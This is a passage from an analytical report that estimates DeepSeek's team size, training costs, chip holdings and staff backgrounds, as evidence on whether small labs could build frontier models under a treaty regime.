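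## Estimating how many people are behind a model

The argument from small labs also depends on their teams having been small. Outsiders can't see a lab's payroll, so they usually count the names at the end of a technical report. Scher and colleagues got their figure of 199 people for DeepSeek-V3 this way. The appendix to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) has 199 entries, but two people appear twice. Thirty-one entries are data annotators, who label or write training examples, and 18 are business and compliance staff. The other 150 are researchers and engineers, ten of whom had already left. The same appendix can therefore support a team size of 199, 197, 150 or 140, depending on what the number is for.

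### Five counts that people confuse

Company headcount covers everyone the company employs, from chip engineers to accountants. Technical staff are the researchers and engineers, including those working on other projects. Credited authors are the people the company chose to name. The people who worked on one model are everyone whose work went into it, whether or not the company named or employed them. The core is the group without whom the project would have failed.

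The sizes of the core and the working team matter most for a treaty, because a secret project would need both, but they are the hardest to measure. The table shows what an outsider can learn from the author list in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes the model DeepSeek released in April 2026.

| Count | DeepSeek around the release of V4 |
|---|---|
| Company headcount | At least 308 |
| Technical staff | At least 260 |
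| Credited authors | 318 |
| People who worked on V4 | Unknown |
| Core | Unknown, perhaps 4 to 31 |

The figures for headcount and technical staff leave out ten people whom DeepSeek marked as departed. They are also based on the assumption that everyone else on the list was an employee.

It is hard to count the people behind one model because models build on each other. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, studied the researchers credited on DeepSeek's first five main papers for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. DeepSeek credited 156 people on DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024, but only 39 a month later on DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a programming model that started from a partly trained copy of V2. A government that could get hold of V2 might need only 39 people to do the same, but one starting from scratch would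 also need a team like the one that made V2.

DeepSeek labeled 4 of Coder-V2's 39 authors as core contributors, and 18 of the 194 on its reasoning model R1. Zegart and Johnston instead looked for people credited on all five papers, and called the 31 they found the Key Team. But people can appear on every paper because they have been at a company for a long time, even if it doesn't depend on them. DeepSeek marked one member of the Key Team as departed in its V3 report and three more in its V4 report. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), which covers a model from September, lists none of the four as authors, and lists two other members under business and compliance. DeepSeek could evidently still train strong models without some of the 31, though they may have been essential in 2024, before their colleagues had learned what they knew.

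### What contributor lists add and leave out

Google credited 1,135 people on Gemini 1.5, almost six times as many as DeepSeek did on V3. Google probably did have a larger team, because Gemini 1.5 handles images, audio and video, which takes extra specialists, and Google has far more staff to draw on. But the two companies may also have different rules about whom to name.

Other lists suggest that the number of names depends heavily on a company's rules for whom to credit. OpenAI also employs thousands of people, but it credited 265 on the document that accompanied its o1 model, less than a quarter of Google's number, and 470 on GPT-5. DeepSeek's list for V4.1-Flash has 591 entries, 465 of them researchers and engineers. It is probably longer than OpenAI's lists because DeepSeek names nearly everyone who works there, while OpenAI names only some of the people who contributed.

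Author lists can include people who did little of the work and leave out others who contributed. *DeepSearchQA* (2026), a paper from Google researchers about a test for AI research assistants, has 21 authors. Five of them are "sponsors", senior people who backed the project and gave technical guidance. The paper thanks the experts who helped collect the test questions but doesn't name them. If Google followed the same custom for Gemini 1.5, its list of 1,135 names would include some executives and leave out many annotators. In the *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a family of coding models, 6 of the 38 authors form a "Leadership and Senior Advisory Committee". Some of the six may have done substantial work, but outsiders can't tell. The list of contributors also includes "IQuest Coder", the name of the model.

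It is hard to find out whom an author list omits. DeepSeek's first main paper, in January 2024, had 86 authors. Zegart and Johnston found another 53 people whom DeepSeek had listed under data annotation, business, compliance and design but not as authors. Adding them raises the total by 62 percent. DeepSeek made 40 of them authors on later papers, so anyone who counted only authors would have mistaken a change in its authorship rules for hiring.

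Something similar may have happened again in 2026. DeepSeek's V4 list has no section for data annotators. The names of three annotators from the V3 list are missing from it, but they return five months later on the V4.1-Flash list, under business and compliance. The three could have left and come back, or the later names could belong to different people, but more likely they worked at DeepSeek throughout and the V4 list left them out. DeepSeek's lists grew from 318 entries to 591 in those five months, and the business section alone grew from 48 to 126. Some of this increase may come from a broader rule about whom to name rather than from hiring.

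None of DeepSeek's contributor lists covers outside help very well. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes training tasks built partly from work sessions recorded by the company's own employees and by unnamed "external partners". Labs also buy labeled data from contractors, whose workers rarely appear in a technical report. Contributor lists can also leave out engineers at a parent company. DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, and a High-Flyer engineer who kept the computing cluster running might or might not count as a contributor.

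### Other public traces

Code repositories store source code online and record who made each change, so unlike an alphabetical author list, they can show who does a particular kind of work. For example, DeepSeek has published two packages of low-level code for AI chips, DeepGEMM and TileKernels. It names five authors for the first and seven for the second, and two people seem to be on both lists, so about ten people wrote the published versions. But labs keep most of their training code private. A company can also upload a finished package from a single account, which hides everyone else who worked on it, and some contributors may be outside volunteers.

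Profiles on sites such as LinkedIn give job titles, dates and former employers, and sometimes reveal staff who aren't named in any report. But people write these profiles themselves, and many exaggerate their roles or forget to update their profiles after changing jobs. LinkedIn is also much less common in China than in the United States, so a search that finds most of an American lab's engineers might find only a few of a Chinese lab's.

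Researchers who combine profiles with author lists also have to decide whether two names belong to the same person. This is especially hard with Chinese names in the Latin alphabet, because many different names share a spelling. DeepSeek's V4 author list has two people called Yao Li. Zegart and Johnston took career histories from OpenAlex, a public catalog of research papers, which linked DeepSeek authors to Boston Children's Hospital, Pfizer and a cancer center in Texas. It seems likely that the catalog merged some of them with medical researchers of the same name, though a few AI engineers may have worked at such places.

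Matching errors can affect even simple counts. The Hoover Institution's June 2026 update of the study reports that 31 people appear on all seven of DeepSeek's main papers, the same number as on the first five. Anyone on all seven must also be on the first five, but one of the original 31 isn't on the list for V4, one of the seven papers. One of the two counts is therefore probably off by at least one person.

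Job advertisements show the skills a lab wants and where it plans to put people, often before those people appear in any other source. They are a poor basis for a headcount, because one advertisement might fill twenty positions or none, and companies sometimes leave old advertisements online to collect applications.

The annual reports that Chinese companies file with a public government register generally show how many employees each company enrolled in social insurance. Few other figures come from payroll records rather than publicity. Each count covers one legal entity, so an analyst has to find every subsidiary and add up the counts. The counts can miss interns, contractors and anyone insured through a parent company or an outside employment agency. They don't separate engineers from other staff, and they can be more than a year old.

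A prospectus, the document a company publishes before it sells shares on a stock exchange, is usually the best source where one exists. It often divides employees by function, and the company can face legal penalties for misleading investors. But the company has some freedom to decide who counts as research staff, and may prefer a high number because investors like to see a strong technical team. The total headcount also includes people who sell the product or adapt it for customers. Labs that don't sell shares to the public don't have to publish a prospectus.

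Press reports can be more recent than any official document. Their figures tend to come from founders, recruiters or former employees, and reporters don't always say which of the five counts they mean. A founder might mention a team of 100, meaning only researchers, and a reporter might write that the company has 100 employees. Other outlets then repeat the number, so ten articles may all be based on one remark.

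### A worked estimate from two DeepSeek lists

Ecologists have a method for counting animals they can't see all at once, called capture-recapture. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, they catch some, tag them and put them back. Later they catch a second batch. If a fifth of that batch has tags, the original catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish in the lake. With n₁ animals in one catch, n₂ in the other and some overlap between them:

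population ≈ n₁ × n₂ / overlap

The same calculation works on two author lists, with people in place of fish. DeepSeek's V3 list has 150 researchers and engineers, and its V4 list has 270. Exactly 128 names appear on both:

150 × 270 / 128 ≈ 316

This suggests that DeepSeek had about 316 researchers and engineers when it released V4, and that 46 of them were missing from the list. The standard formula for sampling error gives a margin of about 15 people either way, so the estimate looks quite precise.

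But the 46 missing people probably don't exist. The method assumes that nobody joins or leaves between the two catches, and the two models came out sixteen months apart. The estimate exceeds 270 only because 22 people on the V3 list don't appear on the V4 list under the same name, and there are ordinary explanations for all 22:

- Nine had already left by the time of the V3 report, which marks them as departed. (A tenth apparently came back.)
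- Four appear on the V3 list with initials, and someone with a matching full name is on the V4 list. "Y.K. Li", for instance, is probably YuKun Li.
- Nine simply disappear. None of them is on the V4.1-Flash list either, so they had most likely left too.

If 18 people left and four changed how they write their names, then everyone who stayed is on both lists. The formula then gives 132 × 270 / 132 = 270, the length of the V4 list, so these lists give no sign of uncredited researchers or engineers.

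Staff turnover pushes the estimate up. When a company is both losing and hiring people, the formula gives roughly the number of later staff divided by the share of earlier staff who stayed. A lab with 400 people that had kept 80 percent of its earlier staff would appear to have 500. Using lists published closer together reduces this error.

A permanent core has the opposite effect. In an invented example, a lab has 400 technical staff. It credits the same 100 senior people on every report, and each of the other 300 has a one-in-three chance of being on any given list. Each list then has about 200 names, and any two lists share about 133, made up of the 100 senior people and about 33 others. The formula gives 200 × 200 / 133, or about 300, which is 100 too few because the senior people increase the overlap and make the lists look more complete than they are.

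The two errors can partly cancel out, but an analyst can't count on that. People whom a lab never credits are a worse problem, because the method assumes that everyone has some chance of being listed. If DeepSeek had 50 more engineers but left them off every list, the estimate would not change.

### How large the error could be

For a lab that publishes lists by role and isn't trying to hide anyone, a reasonable range for technical staff is from about 10 percent below the listed number to 25 percent above it. These limits are partly judgment. The lower limit allows for departed staff, who made up 7 percent of the researchers and engineers on the V3 list and 4 percent on the V4 list. It also allows for mislabeled roles, since DeepSeek moved six people from research and engineering to business and compliance between V4 and V4.1-Flash. The upper limit allows for interns, contractors and parent-company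 engineers, though the DeepSeek lists contain no direct evidence of them. For V4, the range is roughly 240 to 340 people.

The range for everyone who contributed should be much wider, from the full length of the author list to about twice that. DeepSeek's first author list left out annotators and support staff, which made it too short by more than a third, even before counting any contractors. For V4, the total would be between 320 and 640.

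An analyst also has to allow for the age of the list. The number of researchers and engineers on DeepSeek's lists grew by 72 percent in the five months between V4 and V4.1-Flash. Part of that growth may reflect a change in whom DeepSeek names, but a list from last year can still be badly out of date for a lab that is hiring quickly.

None of these errors is large enough to overturn the premise that DeepSeek's team was small when it built V3. Doubling the 150 researchers and engineers gives 300, far fewer than the thousands who work at the largest labs. The premise is weaker for DeepSeek's more recent models, because by September 2026 the company listed 465 researchers and engineers, near the upper limit for a small team.

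If a lab wants to hide its size, the range of plausible headcounts becomes much wider, almost entirely at the high end. The easiest step is to stop publishing names. A lab can also spread its staff across several companies, hire through agencies, and ask engineers to take down their profiles. DeepSeek already lists some authors only as "Ryan X." or "Z.Y. Z.", though it may have ordinary reasons, such as privacy or protection from recruiters.

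Coder-V2's author list was a quarter as long as V2's, although Coder-V2 depended on V2 and DeepSeek had no apparent wish to mislead anyone. So an analyst who finds traces of 40 people at a secretive lab should treat 40 as a minimum and consider 160 or more entirely possible. Finding the same low number in several places would not help much, because a lab that was hiding people would try to keep them out of all its author lists, job advertisements and company filings.

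## What DeepSeek's small training budget does and does not include

The idea that small labs work on modest budgets comes mostly from DeepSeek's December 2024 statement that training V3 cost about $5.6 million. That figure is believable for the final run, which produced the released model, but it leaves out almost everything DeepSeek had to pay for before it could start that run.

### Where the $5.6 million comes from

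V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips for just under two months. (The H800 is a version of the H100 made for China. It calculates as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly.) DeepSeek counted the hours that the chips ran and assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour:

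2,788,000 chip-hours × $2 = $5,576,000

The rule of thumb for training compute makes it possible to check the hours:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Pre-training took 2,664,000 of the chip-hours, so each chip averaged about 343 trillion operations per second. That is 35 percent of the H100's usual peak, which is normal for a large run. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in a shorter number format that can run about twice as fast, so the chips could in principle have averaged more. These figures give no reason to think that DeepSeek hid part of the run.

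V3's training run still used little compute for what it produced. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4o took between 1 and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 3 to 15 times as much as V3. V3 beat GPT-4o on benchmarks, but Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeek Debates* that it also came out seven months later. They cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 4 to 10 every year, which is a factor of 2.2 to 3.8 over seven months. Timing could therefore explain the whole saving if GPT-4o was at the low end of Epoch AI's range. At the high end, V3 took four to seven times less compute than the trend alone would predict, and DeepSeek's engineering would deserve most of the credit.

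### What DeepSeek left out

DeepSeek's report states that its $5.6 million figure excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a design to see whether it matters.) DeepSeek never claimed that the figure was the whole cost, and Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* blames the confusion mainly on the public reaction.

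The figure also excludes salaries. DeepSeek credited 150 researchers and engineers on V3, and a year of their work would have cost more than the run even if they earned only $38,000 each on average. They probably earned far more, since Patel and colleagues mention reported offers of over $1.3 million to promising candidates. The chips are another large expense. Patel and colleagues say DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centers, and a cluster the size of V3's costs more than $60 million to buy. DeepSeek could use its chips again after V3, so it makes sense to count only the hours the run used. But a newcomer would have to buy a cluster or find someone willing to rent one out, and pay again for each failed attempt.

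DeepSeek did not publish the cost of R1, the reasoning model it built from V3, until September 2025, when it appeared in the supplementary material of a paper in Nature, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The table combines the cost breakdown in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) with the one for V3.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
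| V3 pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending V3 to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 itself | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The $294,000 for R1's three stages excludes V3, which cost 19 times as much and without which R1 would not exist. Many people took the smaller figure as the price of a reasoning model. The table leaves out DeepSeek's earlier tests of the method on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters. Experiments add up quickly even within the R1 figures, where R1-Zero took more than twice as much computing as R1 itself.

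### How many chips DeepSeek had

Patel and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis made the best-known estimate of DeepSeek's total spending. In January 2025, they believed the company had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including about 10,000 H800s and about 10,000 H100s. They estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and $944 million to operate. DeepSeek shared the chips with its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, which also used them for trading.

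The $1.6 billion works out to $32,000 per chip, close to the market price of an H100, so it can't be much more reliable than the chip count. The H100s are the most disputed part of that count. U.S. export rules barred Nvidia from selling them to China, and American officials suspected DeepSeek of having them anyway. DeepSeek says it trained R1 on 512 H800s, and Nvidia confirmed it had delivered those chips before the restrictions took effect, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. Neither statement covers any other chips DeepSeek may have owned.

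Patel and colleagues also suspected that DeepSeek had not disclosed how much computing R1 took because doing so would reveal a larger fleet of chips. DeepSeek later reported that the final runs for R1-Zero and R1 together used 512 chips for less than twelve days. Those runs don't support the suspicion, though it could still be right about the unpublished experiments.

High-Flyer's earlier purchases probably matter more than the exact count. It bought 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in 2021, before the U.S. restricted exports and two years before it founded DeepSeek. So DeepSeek started with a cluster that few new companies could have afforded.

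### Why experiments cost more than the final run

Much of a lab's research computing goes into the test runs that come before the main one. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said that a lab wants to be sure its algorithms are right before it bets on a long pre-training run, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Many of these tests fail, and some of the successful ones are expensive too. A team at DeepSeek spent several months developing a way to reduce the memory a model needs while it answers. Labs also use computing power to generate synthetic data and train models they never release.

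*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three labs spent on their final training runs with their total spending on computing for research and development. Two of them, MiniMax and Zhipu, are Chinese labs much smaller than the third, and disclosed their spending before selling shares in Hong Kong.

| Lab | Period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
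|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Zhipu | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The OpenAI figure is the least certain. Epoch AI based it on press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the spending for the last quarter of that year was a projection. The documents listed $3 billion for training, plus $1 billion for research that OpenAI was spreading over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed the research was spread over two years, so it doubled the $1 billion. The share for final runs would rise to about 12 percent if the period were one year and fall to about 8 percent if it were three, so the conclusion doesn't depend on this guess. GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of the final-run spending. The middle of Epoch AI's ranges for that model's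 cluster, training duration and price gives a cost of about $390 million.

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the company's video models, the share drops to about 12 percent, which Denain and Wu treat as a lower bound. Labs that follow others should need fewer experiments, because they can see what worked, but these figures are weak evidence of that. They cover only three labs, and Zhipu's share is very close to OpenAI's.

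If DeepSeek's share was between OpenAI's and MiniMax's, the $5.9 million for V3 and R1 would imply $26 million to $61 million of research computing. The true figure is probably higher, because the shares cover all of a lab's released models and DeepSeek released several others in 2024. The Decoder reports outside estimates for V3 ranging from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars.

The fleet estimate points toward the high end. If DeepSeek and High-Flyer had 20,000 H800s and H100s, those chips could supply about 175 million chip-hours a year, of which V3 used only 1.6 percent. Experiments that took ten times as many hours as V3 would still leave more than four fifths of the capacity. So either DeepSeek experimented much more heavily than OpenAI in proportion to its final runs, or most of the chips were doing something else, such as trading and answering users' questions, or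 Patel and colleagues overestimated the fleet. Outsiders can't tell which is true, so a precise total for V3 is of little use.

### DeepSeek after V3

DeepSeek used about three times as much compute for V4-Pro, the larger of the two models it released in April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* gives 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The report's account of pre-training includes no chip-hours or cost. At V3's speed and price, the run would have cost about $16 million, and the smaller V4-Flash another $4 million. The real figure is probably higher, because DeepSeek gradually lengthened the training texts to a million tokens, and the rule of thumb leaves out the extra computation needed to relate distant parts of a text to each other.

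V4's training was also less smooth than V3's, for which DeepSeek reported no rollbacks. V4's loss kept spiking, and returning to an earlier checkpoint didn't prevent more spikes. The engineers found two fixes but say they don't fully understand why either works. One slowed training by about 20 percent while it was on. Post-training became more elaborate too, as DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, then trained a single model to learn from all of them.

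It is unclear which chips DeepSeek used. Huawei acknowledged that its processors played a role, but the split between Huawei and Nvidia chips is unknown, according to Quartz (2026). An unnamed Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Nvidia's most advanced chips despite export controls. A rental price of $2 an hour would be a poor estimate of the cost of smuggled chips, or of Huawei chips that required DeepSeek to rewrite its software.

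Still, $20 million or even $50 million would be cheap for a model of this kind. The compute for DeepSeek's largest run grew by a factor of about 2.2 per year between V3 and V4. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts growth in the cost of leading models at a factor of 2 to 3.5 per year, so DeepSeek's compute growth is near the bottom of that range.

The company as a whole has become much more expensive. High-Flyer funded DeepSeek with its own money until June 2026, when DeepSeek completed its first outside funding round. The round raised 50 billion yuan from investors including Tencent, the battery maker CATL and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek计划所有部门的规模扩大1倍 融资后大举招聘* (2026). That is about $7.4 billion, or 1,300 times the headline cost of V3. A second round followed in the autumn. It was worth nearly $16 billion, some of it from state-backed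 institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, or about $15 billion according to Faisal's *DeepSeek Founder Liang Wenfeng Is Now Worth $55 Billion* (2026).

Much of the money seems to be going into hardware. Huxiu's *融了500亿，梁文锋开始大搞基建了* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, which is also recruiting more widely, has advertised for engineers to design data centers from site selection onward and for staff to run one in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. The article's prediction that DeepSeek will build on the scale of a gigawatt is a guess from the job descriptions.

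DeepSeek's prices are still very low, but they are poor evidence about the cost of training because they depend on the cost of running a finished model and on how much profit DeepSeek wants. At its release, for example, V4-Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens, compared with $30 at OpenAI and $25 at Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026).

So DeepSeek is still a good example of cheap training runs, but no longer of a cheap lab. It remains small next to OpenAI, which Epoch AI estimates has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026 alone, more than twice what DeepSeek raised in its two rounds combined. The premise that small labs had modest budgets therefore holds only in comparison with the leaders, because most start-ups and universities could not afford a budget like DeepSeek's.

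A newcomer repeating V3 today would avoid some of DeepSeek's costs, because DeepSeek has published the design and the weights, but would still need a cluster, a team able to run the chips as efficiently as DeepSeek did, and money for mistakes. Interconnects estimated that only three to five other labs had done this kind of optimization well. The $5.6 million shows how efficiently an experienced team with its own chips could carry out one run, and a team without that experience should expect to spend several times as much.

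Many governments could afford even $1.6 billion, and a state that already had the chips and the team could do another run for very little extra. At V3's efficiency, a run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would cost about $1.6 million, which inspectors would be unlikely to notice in a national budget.

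## Who trained DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek's training runs were cheap partly because its engineers already knew how to run their chips well. The fourth premise of the argument from small labs is that these engineers had not learned this at a leading lab. Public records mostly support that premise. But many of DeepSeek's recruits came from China's best universities, and they had far more chips to practice on than most graduates get.

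### The founder's account

Liang Wenfeng explained his hiring policy in May 2023, the month his hedge fund, High-Flyer, named its new AI company DeepSeek. In *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), the interviewer said some investors thought that many of the right people might work only at places like OpenAI and Facebook's research lab. Liang replied that experience matters for short-term goals, but that basic ability, creativity and love of the work matter more over a longer period. He thought China had plenty of suitable candidates. High-Flyer already filled most of its core technical jobs with people who had graduated within the past year or two. Liang thought experienced people do things the usual way without thinking, while beginners keep trying until they find what fits the situation.

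Liang gave a similar account a year later, in an interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He said the people behind DeepSeek-V2 were mostly new graduates of top universities, doctoral students in their fourth or fifth year, and others who had graduated a few years earlier. None had come back from overseas. He accepted that the world's top 50 experts might not be in China, but thought DeepSeek could perhaps train such people itself. He estimated that the best Chinese labs then needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to model design and training methods, and another factor of two to less efficient use of data.

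According to meeting minutes leaked in July 2026, Liang called DeepSeek's staff "a bunch of very ordinary people" and said they could spend about half their working time on whatever they liked (Royle, 2026, *Despite China’s 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don’t*).

Liang has reasons to play down his employees' talent. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* observes that he carefully avoids glorifying individual researchers, and praise would presumably also attract recruiters. A homegrown team also suits DeepSeek's reputation as a national champion. Graduates of China's top universities are ordinary only compared with famous researchers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought DeepSeek had hired "unfathomable geniuses", though he was judging from the quality of its work, not from knowledge of its staff.

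### A hedge fund with its own clusters

High-Flyer supplied DeepSeek with both engineers and chips. By Liang's account, the fund had 100 graphics processors in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. It kept the first few hundred in a commercial data center, then built its own server room when it had too many to fit there. Its first supercomputer, Firefly I, had 1,100 processors and cost about 200 million yuan. Firefly II, which held the 10,000 A100s, cost a billion yuan. Liang said that trading alone would have needed only a few chips, and that the fund bought the rest out of curiosity about what AI could do. Fortune (2025) reports that one of his business partners didn't take the plan for a 10,000-chip cluster seriously, because he thought only giants like ByteDance and Alibaba could build one.

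High-Flyer lent DeepSeek some of its staff at the beginning, so DeepSeek presumably had people who had spent years keeping large clusters running. Such experience was rare in China. According to a press report that 于 cites, no more than five Chinese companies had over 10,000 GPUs in 2023.

The recruits then got unusually good practice. In 2024, anyone on the team could use the training cluster without approval. V2's memory-saving design, which DeepSeek kept in V3, started as one young researcher's personal idea before the company assigned a team to it. Most people also worked on several models in quick succession, and Hugging Face believes people learn this work by repeating it. Zegart and Johnston found that 145 of 222 authors had worked on at least three of DeepSeek's first five main papers, which all came out within about a year.

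DeepSeek started hiring at the end of 2022 and released V3 two years later. This is fairly good evidence that new graduates can learn the work quickly. But DeepSeek chose its graduates carefully, and very few employers could have offered them the same equipment.

### What the Hoover Institution found

Outsiders can check part of Liang's account because DeepSeek publishes its engineers' names. For the first edition of their study, in April 2025, Zegart and Johnston looked up all 223 people named as authors on the five papers in the OpenAlex catalog. They collected each person's publications, citation counts and institutional affiliations as far back as 1989, then traced moves between countries. They found profiles for 211 authors and affiliations for 201. The Hoover Institution's June 2026 update added the papers on V3.2 and V4.

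| | 2025 edition | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only Chinese affiliations | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Any U.S. affiliation | 49 | 80 |
| Median citations, all authors | 249 | 681 |
| Average citations, authors with any U.S. affiliation | About 2,200 | 4,108 |
| Size of the Key Team | 31 | 31 |
| Key Team members with only Chinese affiliations | 14 of the 28 with data | 10 |

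In the first edition, 197 of the 201 authors (98 percent) had a Chinese affiliation at some point, although a shorter version of the study, *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI’s Talent Base* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), gives the figure as 89 percent. A quarter of the authors had links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences or its institutes, and Peking and Tsinghua universities were the next most common affiliations. Of the 49 authors with an American affiliation, 31 had one for only a single year, and nine for five years or more.

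More than half of the authors had apparently never studied or worked abroad, so China may no longer need other countries to train its AI researchers. But the results also suggest that the people who mattered most were experienced and fairly international. In early 2025, the median Key Team member had 501 citations, twice the figure for all of DeepSeek's authors and well above the 338 for the authors credited on OpenAI's o1. In the 2026 figures, two thirds of the Key Team had studied or worked abroad, compared with just under half of all authors. Zegart and Johnston call DeepSeek a story of homegrown talent but reject the idea that its staff were inexperienced.

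The readings are compatible, because a lab can have a core of people with experience abroad and many local junior staff. But the evidence for the international core is weaker than it appears from the numbers.

### Why the catalog makes the team look more international

OpenAlex may have confused even Liang with someone who shares his name. The 2025 edition has him moving back and forth between China and the United States. But according to ChinaTalk's interview, he studied at Zhejiang University and has an entirely local background, unlike many founders of Chinese quantitative funds. OpenAlex also lists Dejian Yang, one of the four core contributors to DeepSeek-Coder-V2, at Pharmaron, a company that does research for drug makers.

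The records of the nine authors who stayed longest in the United States look especially doubtful. Zegart and Johnston name three of them. Zhenda Xie is listed with eight years at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Optica, a professional society for optics, and Minghua Zhang with more than a decade at Stony Brook University in New York. A physicist named Zhenda Xie works on quantum optics, and a climate scientist named Minghua Zhang works at Stony Brook, so the catalog probably confused the DeepSeek engineers with these scientists. The nine averaged 4,541 citations each and account for well over a third of all citations in the U.S.-affiliated group, so a few mistakes among them could change the group's average a lot.

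When the catalog merges an engineer's record with someone else's, the engineer gains the other person's jobs and citations. The catalog can also split one person's record in two, which has the opposite effect, but a merger with an established scientist can add thousands of citations. So the errors probably make DeepSeek's staff look more experienced and more international than they are.

The change in the Key Team's figures is hard to explain without such errors. The first edition listed 14 members with purely Chinese careers, and the update listed ten. Some could have gone abroad in between, but 27 of the original 31 were still at DeepSeek in April 2026, according to the author list in *DeepSeek-V4*. More likely, the catalog added foreign affiliations to their records, rightly or wrongly.

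Missing records may also hide careers spent entirely in China. The first edition had affiliations for 90 percent of authors, but the update has them for only 76 percent. Zegart and Johnston found that authors without affiliation data in 2025 had published very little and were probably junior. The share of authors who have spent their careers entirely in China is 53.5 percent, but it would rise to 65 percent if all 85 authors without affiliation data in 2026 had done so and fall to 41 percent if none had. The 65 percent figure is probably closer to the truth.

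Citations are a poor measure of experience here, particularly in the update. Whenever a new paper cites DeepSeek-R1, all of its nearly 200 authors gain a citation, including those who did very little of the work. The Hoover Institution acknowledges that the rise since 2025 partly reflects the attention DeepSeek's own papers received. The first edition is a better guide, because Zegart and Johnston collected its data in February 2025, weeks after R1 came out. But its comparison with OpenAI isn't quite fair, because it compares a core group chosen for long service at DeepSeek with everyone credited on o1. The median for all DeepSeek authors, 249 citations, is lower than OpenAI's. A researcher can also be well cited without ever having had to rescue a failing training run.

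The study is even less useful for estimating how many Chinese researchers return home from abroad. In the update, 70.3 percent of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. But DeepSeek is a Chinese company, so people who stayed at American labs had almost no chance of being in the sample. If anything, the share is surprisingly low. The first edition lists Peiyi Wang and Ruiqi Ge as having stayed in the United States, yet both were on DeepSeek's staff list more than a year later. Researchers who want to measure how many people return need to follow a group chosen without regard to where its members ended up, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) did with a sample of leading AI researchers from an earlier study.

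### Whether they had worked at a leading lab

The fourth premise is about employers, but both readings of the Hoover study are about countries. An engineer who spent a year at Boston College learned nothing there about how OpenAI trains its models, while someone who never left Beijing might have learned a lot at an American company's lab there.

The study's first edition lists every American institution where a DeepSeek author had an affiliation. Google appears once, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta don't appear. The catalog lists Google as that author's current affiliation, so the person may have moved there from DeepSeek, or may be someone else with the same name. The data therefore show at most one person among 201 who had worked at a leading American lab.

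Some former employees of those labs could still be missing from the data, because OpenAlex relies on the affiliations that people put on their papers, and many engineers at private companies don't publish. Only 17 of the 499 institutions in the study were private companies. But DeepSeek has attracted intense press attention since January 2025, and a core group of former OpenAI or Google engineers would have been hard to hide for this long.

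Microsoft is a more important exception. The catalog links Daya Guo, a core contributor to both Coder-V2 and R1, to Microsoft Research. Older papers show that several of his colleagues interned there as students. Damai Dai, another member of the Key Team, was an intern at Microsoft when he led the work on *StableMoE* (2022), a paper about how mixture-of-experts models assign text to their experts. DeepSeek's main models all depend on doing this well. *Swin Transformer V2* (2021), from Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing, lists Zhenda Xie, Yutong Lin and Yixuan Wei as authors, and all three names appear in V4's author list. The overlap is almost certainly not a coincidence, since all three names come from the same small group.

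So Liang's description of the V2 team as local may be accurate, but a foreign company helped train some of DeepSeek's researchers. This qualifies the fourth premise without overturning it. The internships taught them how to do research and gave Dai direct practice with a design DeepSeek would use, but could not have taught anyone to run a project like V3. *Swin Transformer V2* describes an image-recognition model with 3 billion parameters, while V3 has 671 billion.

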